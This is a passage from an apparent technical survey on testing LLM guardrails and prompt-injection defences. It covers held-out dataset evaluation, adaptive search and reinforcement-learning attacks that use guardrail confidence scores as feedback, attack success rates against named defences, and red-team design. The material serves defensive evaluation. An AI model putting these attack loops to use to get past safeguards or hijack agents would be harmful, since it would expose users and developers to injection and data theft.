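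Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Either the public datasets represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case classifiers that need little compute are sufficient, or the datasets are too limited to show the advantages of guardrails that need more. The second seems more likely, because the forest caught over a third fewer attacks when it moved from one group of public datasets to another. That drop would be odd if either group covered the full range of jailbreaks.

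### Holding out whole datasets and families

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a detector gains from training on other examples from the same source. He gathered 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. When he instead held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

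The overall figure hides large differences. Six datasets came with an official test portion, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training (on somewhat different samples):

| Dataset | Rest of the dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| safeguard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
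| qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The Enron row shows how often detectors raised false alarms. A detector trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails, while one trained without Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%. A guardrail installed on a company's mail server is like the second detector, because its developer has never seen that company's mail.

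Shortcuts could explain the gap, though Fomin doesn't claim that they do. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Of the 17 datasets (Fomin merged two), 11 contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these reveals the label. But removing the 14 features Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUC. Some of the gap may also be an artefact of pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem failed to close the gap.

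Holding out a dataset doesn't necessarily hold out a whole family of attacks, because a similar dataset may remain in training. Two of Fomin's datasets consist of plainly harmful requests. The detector caught 71.1% of these requests when he held out the datasets one at a time, but only 44.6% when he held out both together. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents, removing the whole category changed the result by about one point.

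Some detectors do very well on attack families left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one that looks for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. Its developers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family on average, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, so the detector was never tested on a new one. The harmless prompts used for training and testing also came from the same pool. A detector that had learned to flag anything unlike that pool would have got the same score.

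*BASIS* (2026) reports that a detector trained on any one of six types of injection also worked on the other five. The six are simple, non-adaptive types, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or faking the end of a task, and one is a combination. The result is good evidence that these six types have something in common that a detector can learn, but weaker evidence about how a detector would perform on a new type.

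### New languages, settings and goals

Changing the language or setting of an attack can help it evade a detector, even when the technique is familiar. In Fomin's experiment, the detector caught 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks when that set was left out of training. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a small language model to detect injections. It caught 43.5% of the injections in computer code and nearly all of those elsewhere.

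Results on new goals are harder to interpret, because developers disagree about what a guardrail should block. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails against rules from eight fields, including finance, law and education. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on requests that would break the EU's AI Act. Meta may never have meant it to enforce the Act. If so, the low score matters to a buyer who needs that protection, but it doesn't show that anyone has got round the guardrail. A tester should decide which goals are in scope before holding any out.

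### A test with newly written prompts

The largest reported fall on private prompts comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. He gave ten open guardrails 1,445 prompts, once each. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The new prompts mostly avoid openly harmful language and present the request as business or academic research, or as an appeal for sympathy. Young reports accuracy on both sets for nine of the ten:

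| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
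| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

One of Young's charts gives the last fall as 6.3 points. Young considers Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at generalising, and suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That is doubtful, because it caught only half of all the attacks in the study and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless prompts. A small fall does not by itself show that a guardrail works, since one that guessed at random would have shown no fall.

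The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that rarely blocks anything scores much better on it. A rough recalculation from Young's totals, counting only attacks, still shows a drop for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B each caught nearly the same share of attacks in both sets.

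### How much 145 prompts can tell

If a guardrail classifies a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on prompts of the same kind is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, $\hat p = 0.338$ and $n = 145$, which gives an interval of 0.338 ± 0.077, or about 26% to 42%. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the interval is about 42% to 58%.

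The uncertainty in a fall in accuracy combines the uncertainty in both scores. Qwen3Guard's fall of 57 points has an interval of about 49 to 65, so chance can't explain it. Granite's has an interval of about −2 to 15, so its accuracy may not have fallen at all. Measuring Qwen3Guard's accuracy on new prompts to within ±5 points would take about 345 prompts.

The formula treats the prompts as independent, but prompts that one person writes to a common pattern are not. Suppose the 145 prompts form nine equal groups, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure). The set would then carry about as much information as 36 independent prompts, and Qwen3Guard's interval would widen to roughly 18% to 49%. Adding prompts based on new ideas would narrow the interval much more than adding variants of the same ones.

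The formula also fails when the attack success rate is near zero. If a defence stops all 30 attacks from a held-out family, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. A better rule is that when none of $n$ attacks succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, which here is 10%.

### Why Qwen3Guard might have fallen so far

Contamination is one possible explanation. Qwen3Guard may well have trained on some of the public jailbreaks in Young's test, since they date largely from 2022 and 2023 and have circulated widely. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) identified leaked test data as a problem in 57% of the papers on language model security that it reviewed. But contamination is unlikely to account for the whole 57-point gap. In the same paper's experiment with models that detect vulnerable code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised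 F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. If guardrails behave similarly, only a nearly complete leak would produce a gap as large as Qwen3Guard's.

Overfitting to a style of attack would have the same effect, even if no test prompts had leaked into the training data. A guardrail that has learned to spot explicit requests and elaborate role-play will miss a polite question from someone claiming to be a consultant.

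The new prompts may also be harder, or may not really be attacks. The ten guardrails together misclassified 96.8% of the prompts with a business framing, and the best caught only a quarter. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a plea to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. Guardrails arguably should let these through. Young reports very high agreement between the annotators who labelled the new prompts, but they could all have applied a stricter policy than the one Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard to enforce.

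Young acknowledges that his data can't separate these explanations. Harder prompts and disputed labels probably account for much of the fall, since nearly every guardrail did badly on the same categories. The study shows that a score of 91% on public prompts is a poor predictor of performance on requests in this style, but not that Qwen3Guard memorised anything.

A tester could tell the explanations apart by rewriting the public prompts, keeping each request and technique but changing the words. If accuracy drops on the rewritten prompts, the guardrail was relying on familiar wording. If accuracy holds there but falls sharply on new techniques, the problem is that its training did not cover those techniques. People who don't know which set a prompt came from should label both sets, so that the tester can discard any "attacks" the labellers consider harmless.

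### Building a held-out test

1. **Group the attacks by technique before splitting.** Every prompt that descends from the same seed belongs on the same side of the split. Shire and Kim did this for their benchmark. It helps to record the goal, language and source of each attack too, so that the tester can hold those out later.

2. **Remove near-duplicates.** *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) uses two measures. One is the share of test prompts that have any run of 13 consecutive words in common with the training data, which catches copying. The other compares prompts by meaning, much as Barbero and colleagues did with extracted training data, and catches paraphrases of a template that have few exact phrases in common. The threshold needs some care. The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* first tried a rule based on runs of four characters, and abandoned it after it removed over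 90% of their candidate examples.

3. **Hold out whole families, and whole sources of harmless text.** The tester trains the defence once for each family, leaving that family out, and reports every result as well as the average. An average of 90% could mean that the defence catches nine families perfectly and misses the tenth completely. This is cheap for a small classifier but may be too expensive for a large fine-tuned model, in which case the developer has to choose one or two families before training begins.

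4. **Add harmless prompts that look like attacks.** One public set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with words that are typical of injections, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combines it with unfamiliar attacks in a single test. Prompts that people wrote for other purposes are a stricter check. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public sources. Training on specially constructed look-alikes nearly cured the false alarms on similar constructions, but most of those on the outside prompts remained.

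5. **Keep a private set and retire it after use.** People who haven't worked on the defence should write it after training ends. Once developers have used the results to choose between versions, the set has influenced the defence and its scores will be too high. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good versions on 145 prompts, and each version has a true accuracy of 34%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 41% by luck. Versions of the same guardrail tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A set that has gone through another company's interface should also count as used, because that company may keep the prompts.

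### The attacker these tests leave out

The attacks in a held-out test don't depend on the defence, however carefully the test is built. Holding out a family of attacks replaces one fixed distribution with another, so the result is still a static score. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their attacker draws from six types of injection and gets no feedback from the detector. Fomin likewise warns that a detector with a small gap may still fail against someone trying to evade it.

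Two guardrails can therefore each miss 5% of the same private set but offer very different protection, depending on whether the prompts they miss share a feature that an attacker could exploit.

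## Running an adaptive attack against the defence

To learn whether the attacks a defence misses have something in common, a tester has to attack that defence, look at its responses and try again. This takes much more work than running a list of prompts. The success rate of an adaptive attack also depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the defence.

### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. For example, if a developer has told a model to keep a PIN secret, the attacker proposes several messages and scores each by how close the reply came to revealing the PIN. They then select the most promising messages, update how they write the next batch, and start again.

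The attacker needs a score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts. If the only score is whether the PIN appeared, every failed message scores zero, and the loop becomes little more than random guessing. In the search attack that Nasr and colleagues built, a second language model read the target's output, commented on it and graded each attempt from 1 to 10.

The loop has four common versions. *Gradient attacks* use the target's weights to calculate which changes of wording would make the forbidden reply more likely. This works well on images, where every pixel is a number that the attacker can adjust slightly. Text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the calculated change rarely matches an actual token and the attacker has to try the nearest ones. The best-known gradient attack on text makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a string of 20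 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used one against only one defence.

In *reinforcement learning*, the attacker is a language model that earns a reward for high-scoring messages, and training changes its weights so that it writes more messages like them. The same paper gave the attacking model 32 sessions on every case. Each session allowed five attempts, and the model received the target's reply and a score after each one. Progress was sometimes sudden, so a tester who stopped too early would have reported that a defence held when it didn't. Against one defence, the early attempts all failed, then a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

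*Search attacks* do not change the attacking model's weights. A program keeps a pool of past attempts with their scores, shows some of them to a language model, and asks for better ones. It also keeps the pool varied so that it does not fill up with near copies of the first promising idea.

*Human attackers* follow the same loop informally, and they can also use their knowledge of the setting. They are slow and expensive, and their skill varies a lot.

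### Choices to fix and report

Testers should settle five things before they start, because each can change the result considerably.

| Choice | What a test report should state | What Nasr and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker has the weights, sees the model's probabilities, or sees only its final output | Used all three levels, depending on the attack |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns after each attempt | Gave the search attack each guardrail's alarm and its confidence score |
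| Budget | Queries per task, number of fresh starts, people's time | Allowed the search attack 800 queries per scenario and one start |
| Goal | The exact outcome that counts as success | Counted an injection if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it also finished the user's |
| Verification | Who or what decides that an attack succeeded, and who checks | Used programs and models, then checked the attacks by hand |

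Two tests with the same budget can differ greatly in difficulty because the attacker's goals differ. Getting a model to print a fixed, harmless phrase is much easier than getting an assistant to delete a user's files.

### Broken defences in image recognition

Researchers learned from earlier work on image classifiers to expect adaptive attacks. These classifiers can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to the pixels. Many teams published defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

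A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, so that an attacker who followed it got stuck. The classifiers still made mistakes, and attackers could find them by estimating the gradient another way. The researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

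Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. This result is more worrying for anyone reading a developer's own evaluation, because the developers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak or poorly matched to the defence. People who have spent months building a defence also have little reason to spend months more trying to break it.

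Defences for language models are harder to test than defences for image classifiers because testers lack an equally strong automated attack. A gradient algorithm that needed little compute could break most image defences better than any person could, so it served as a standard test. On text, as Nasr and colleagues point out, skilled people still routinely do better than automated attacks. A text defence that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image defence that survived the standard gradient attack.

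### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues released their study of 12 defences in October 2025, and it also appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Seven of the 12 are trained defences: three fine-tuned models and four guardrail classifiers. The other five add instructions to the prompt or rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, and they did no better. (One of these, MELON, also allows a comparison of attackers with different knowledge, which the next section covers.)

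The team picked the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from their failure what share of all defences would fail. The team also left out systems that plan every action before reading any outside material. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the benchmark's tasks.

The clearest result for a fine-tuned model concerns MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B trained to ignore injections. Its developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses simulated email, chat and travel tools. On 80 cases from the same benchmark, the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

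A fixed injection template worked 35% of the time on the original Llama model and 5% of the time on MetaSecAlign, so the training did teach the model to resist familiar attacks. The search attack succeeded on the original model in every case, after a median of 14 queries. On MetaSecAlign the median was 37. Against an attacker who adapts, the training did little more than raise the median by about 23 queries.

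The other two fine-tuned models did at least as badly. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers, a model trained to resist jailbreaks, on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The same kind of attack got StruQ, a model trained to keep data and instructions apart, to produce a target phrase in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. Most of the successful attacks on these models worked by imitating instructions from the system itself.

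### Guardrails and what the attacker could see

The team also put each of the four guardrails in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three are small language models that their developers trained on known attacks and harmless text. Google hasn't disclosed the design of the fourth, Model Armor.

| Guardrail | Fixed template | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
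| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed template, so the template alone was enough to show that they were weak on this benchmark. PIGuard is a better example of a misleading static score. It stopped the template every time, but the search attack still succeeded in 71% of cases. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. A company would probably have to make it more lenient before using it, and nobody knows how much of its resistance would remain.

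The search attack received the guardrail's confidence score after every attempt. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.99 to 0.80 knows that a change helped, which a plain refusal wouldn't reveal. Real attackers may rarely see these scores in practice, but anyone can run a copy of Protect AI, PromptGuard or PIGuard and read them in private. Human attackers also beat the guardrails in a competition where they saw what the assistant did but didn't know that a guardrail might be present.

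The objection is stronger for Model Armor and other closed guardrails. Nasr and colleagues don't report running the same search without the scores, so the 90% figure may be too high for an outsider who sees only whether an attack worked. A tester could easily settle this by running the search with and without the scores.

### Query budgets and combined defences

Another common objection is that testers give attackers an unrealistic amount of computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They accept that a defence may rely on the attacker running out of computing power, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has, and they don't think a defence deserves the same credit if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day.

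This reply is reasonable for research, but the query counts are more useful to a company that wants to know who could attack its product. Against the four guardrails with Gemini, the median search took between 21 and 46 queries, counting only searches that succeeded, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A person could send that many queries in an afternoon, and a script could do it in a few minutes. Someone planning a prompt injection could also practise on their own account with the same assistant, planting text in their own emails, before sending anything to a victim.

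The objection still applies to the attacks that used reinforcement learning. Each time the attacking model went through a case, it made 160 queries, in 32 sessions of five attempts, and it improved only over repeated training. The results for StruQ and Circuit Breakers show that successful attacks exist, but not whether many attackers would have the resources to find them.

Developers also say, fairly, that nobody relies on a single defence. The main experiments tested each defence by itself, but the team also placed each guardrail in front of MetaSecAlign, making four pairs of trained defences. The search attack succeeded 95% of the time against the pair with PromptGuard, 94% with Protect AI, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard.

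The search attack succeeded 61% of the time when PIGuard protected the original Llama model and 64% when it protected MetaSecAlign, the fine-tuned version. With 80 cases, the difference could easily be chance, so the fine-tuning added no visible protection once PIGuard was in place. It did slow the attack, raising the median number of queries from 45 to 93.

The model behind the defence can matter more than the defence. The fixed template never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding PIGuard lowered that to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more parallel searches would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

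None of these experiments included rate limits, account suspensions or staff who watch for suspicious use. Such measures can matter a great deal when an attacker needs dozens of failed attempts before each success, so the objection that the tests leave out the rest of a real system still stands. The results are, however, evidence against the narrower claim that two trained defences will cover each other's gaps.

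### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered. The team could compare people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of these scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29.

That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and one success was enough. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one succeeded.

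The search attack, by contrast, had one start per scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A company that hires one or two testers therefore shouldn't expect them to match the whole group's 100% success rate, and it may find that a good automated search does about as well as they do.

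The competition also shows why success per submission is a poor way to compare defences. Five of the six models tested with PromptGuard had a higher success rate per submission with it than without it. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, so anyone who found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The number of these could easily differ between challenges, so the higher rates probably don't mean that PromptGuard weakened the models. The share of scenarios that anyone breaks and the time to the first success would be less sensitive to these repeat submissions.

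### When the judge makes mistakes

An automated attacker is optimised to raise its score, so it can end up exploiting the judge's errors. In one experiment with StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the target phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but gave no information about the defence. Using an automatic classifier of harmful content as the judge has the same problem, because an attacker can fool the classifier just as it can fool a guardrail.

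Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded this way, and human judges ruled on disputed entries in the competition. These checks mostly answer the objection for their main results. However, the competition's detailed results list 0.0% for two versions of GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector, which is hard to reconcile with people having broken every scenario. Rounding might explain it, or the competition's stricter rule that the assistant also had to finish the user's own task.

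A stronger attacker makes it more important to check the judge's verdicts, since it will find more of the judge's mistakes as well as more of the defence's. A tester with little time should at least read a random sample of the attacks judged successful against each defence, and some of those judged to have failed.

### A second test of the same defences

A paper from June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested several of the same defences on much smaller models. It introduces a new defence called RETA. To show the need for one, RETA's developers ran six adaptive attacks on existing defences, including a search attack with the default settings from Nasr and colleagues. These are average attack success rates on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba:

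| Defence | Fixed attacks (average of five) | Adaptive attacks (average of six) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard scored best of the five defences against fixed attacks, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. But it scored worst against adaptive attacks, where it did no better than having no defence.

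These averages hide the most successful attacks. When RETA's developers counted only the most effective attack on each defence, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that had scored best against fixed attacks. Across all the defences on Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

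The 12.5% for MetaSecAlign seems to contradict the 96% that Nasr and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose a tester runs $m$ attacks, where $\text{ASR}_j$ is the success rate of attack $j$ and $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is the share of cases in which at least one of them works. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{ASR}_j \;\leq\; \max_j \text{ASR}_j \;\leq\; \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$$

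An attacker with all six attacks would use whichever one works on each case, so the quantity on the right is closest to the adaptive score. For example, three attacks that each succeed on a different third of the cases have an average success rate of 33%, but together they succeed on every case.

The attackers in the June study also seem to have been weaker. The developers picked the 40 adaptive cases for their vulnerability, so an attacker who also tried the fixed attacks should have beaten the undefended model on most of them. The search attack succeeded on only 57.5% of them, and the six attacks averaged 32.1%. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded every time against two of the three undefended models they tried, so the two papers' results were far apart even without a defence.

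Model size may explain some of this, although Qwen3-4B is capable enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. It completed 62% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 57% that Nasr and colleagues recorded for Llama-3.3 70B. The choice of model that writes the attacks and the number of queries it may make could matter more than model size. The feedback also differed, since attackers in the June study saw how the agent behaved but not a guardrail's confidence score.

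Each defence is best compared with the undefended model in the same paper. MetaSecAlign's training cut the average success rate of the weaker attackers from 32.1% to 12.5%, but cut that of the stronger search attack only from 100% to 96%. This may be because the training mainly makes attacks take longer to find. If so, an attacker who gives up after 20 queries will do much worse against MetaSecAlign than against the original model, while one who can make 800 will do almost as well.

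After training on attacks generated by another model, RETA kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. Its worst result on Qwen3-4B was three successful attacks in 40 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 20%.

### Attackers who come back after a refusal

An attacker can use feedback across many separate chats or within one long conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an ICML benchmark, focuses on separate chats. The attacker is a language model with access to all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts afresh each time, as if a user had opened a new chat.

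The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, with no added guardrail, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attackers succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (An earlier abstract from Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%.)

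Extra tries alone could explain much of this increase, since an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none of 36. The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so most of the gain in these scenarios came from learning.

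The attacks were also quite specific to their targets. Jain and colleagues resent the input sequences from 62 successful contests unchanged. The attacks worked 67% of the time on the model that the attacker had originally beaten, and 12% of the time on the other two models. A tester who reuses attacks found against another system is therefore running a static test, however adaptive the original search was. Because a third of the repeats failed even on the original target, one failed repeat doesn't mean that a developer has fixed the problem.

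Success varied widely between attackers, with Claude winning 17% of its contests as an attacker, Gemini 12% and GPT-5.4 5%. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low success rate may reflect the attacker's own safety training. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but in three times as many contests.

Even the ranking of the defenders depended on the scoring rule. Under the main rule, attackers beat Claude in 25 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 in 30. Under a broader rule, which also counts a forbidden string that the model quotes while refusing, they beat Claude in 48 and GPT-5.4 in 34. Quoting a password while declining to reveal it is clearly a failure, but some of the extra successes came from the model repeating a string that the attacker had supplied, which may not be one. The objection about automatic judges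 therefore still applies, at least to ranking the models.

A defender that can see earlier rounds of the conversation can be harder to beat. In another control, Claude attacked three models on three scenarios and succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round. The rate fell to 31% when the defender could see the earlier rounds. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker succeeded in only 15%. Testing only long conversations could therefore miss attackers who open a new chat after every refusal.

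### Fifteen models in conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, compared 15 commercial models on single prompts and in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The conversations contained 6,986 attacks in total, or about 466 per model. These are the success rates for eight of the models:

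| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models ranked very differently in conversation than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were almost level on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of all 15 models and Grok the least. GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but in conversation attackers succeeded against it more than twice as often.

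All three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than against single prompts. This is odd because an attacker in a conversation could always open with a single prompt that works, so for the same goals the best conversational attacker must do at least as well. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and the attackers in the conversations may not have used those prompts or pursued the same goals. The Nova results therefore don't show that longer conversations make a model safer. Some of the increases in attack success for other models may also come from the choice of goals.

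The conversational rates are also measured per attack. Conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records and didn't recheck them, so their results are more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes than Nasr and colleagues' results are.

Cisco tested the models without the guardrails that a finished product might add. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it. Cisco's report has no figures on this, and the company sells AI security products. The most useful comparison for someone planning a test is probably between the two versions of Grok. Conversational attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it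 on, so a tester who doesn't record that setting could report either number for what looks like the same model.

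## Red-teaming with and without the training data

Most of the attackers described so far had never seen the defence's training data. They learned about the defence from its answers and, in some tests, its confidence scores. A developer can test how much more attackers would learn from the data by giving it to a *red team*, a group of people recruited to attack a system and report its weaknesses. The developer can also ask a team to attack without the data. The figure from either exercise is easy to misread on its own.

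### What each exercise estimates

A red team without the training data imitates an outside attacker. Suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours on an email assistant, and two of them get it to forward a message it should have kept private. The developer now knows roughly how often people with that skill and access succeed in 40 hours. The result is a poor predictor of how often people would succeed if they had 400 hours or already knew where to look.

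A team with the data imitates a well-informed attacker, such as someone who has downloaded a published dataset or a former contractor who kept a copy. The team starts by reading the data, and can count the attacks by language and setting, look for surface patterns and train a surrogate model. It then spends its remaining time attacking where the defence looks weakest. If it does worse than the team without the data, the developer should consider whether the schedule or the choice of team explains the result before concluding that the data doesn't help attackers.

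If 20% of teams without the training data break the defence in 40 hours and 60% of teams with it do, much of the defence's resistance depends on attackers not having the data. A developer who ran only the exercise without the data might report the 20% as if it applied to every attacker.

### How each can mislead

A team without the training data may miss a gap in the data's coverage. If each new idea has a probability $q$ of landing in the gap, then $n$ independent ideas all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. A team that tries 150 ideas has a 22% chance of missing a gap that one idea in 100 would hit, and an 86% chance of missing a gap that one idea in 1,000 would hit. Real teams probably do worse, because people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas. A team with no Swahili speakers may never try a Swahili calendar invitation, however much time it has.

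A red team with the training data can fixate on ideas it gets from that data. Its members will quickly notice a language with few examples, but they are less likely to think of a technique that the dataset has no category for.

Automated attackers can also end up repeating one kind of attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. The most successful version did so more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept writing variants of one question that worked. The attacker's own early success, rather than a dataset, narrowed its search, but the developer is left with the same problem of having hundreds of reports about one weakness and few about others.

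An easy precaution is to have the informed team spend its first day without the training data, writing down every attack it intends to try. The developer can then see which ideas came from reading the data, and the team can return to the list when the data stops being useful.

The informed team's result can also overstate the near-term risk. Suppose a share $r$ of real attackers have the data. The average success rate is then

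$$r\,A_{\text{with}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{without}}$$

With the rates above and $r = 5\%$, the average is 22%, so a developer who forecast 60% would be far too pessimistic. But this average holds only while informed attackers don't share their methods. Once one of them posts a working attack online, other people can copy it without reading any training data. The 60% forecast may therefore be more accurate for the defence's second year than for its first week.

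### What internal teams gain from access

Perez and colleagues list several advantages that a developer's own red team has over outside attackers. One, which they call the access advantage, is that the internal team can see more of the model and its training data.

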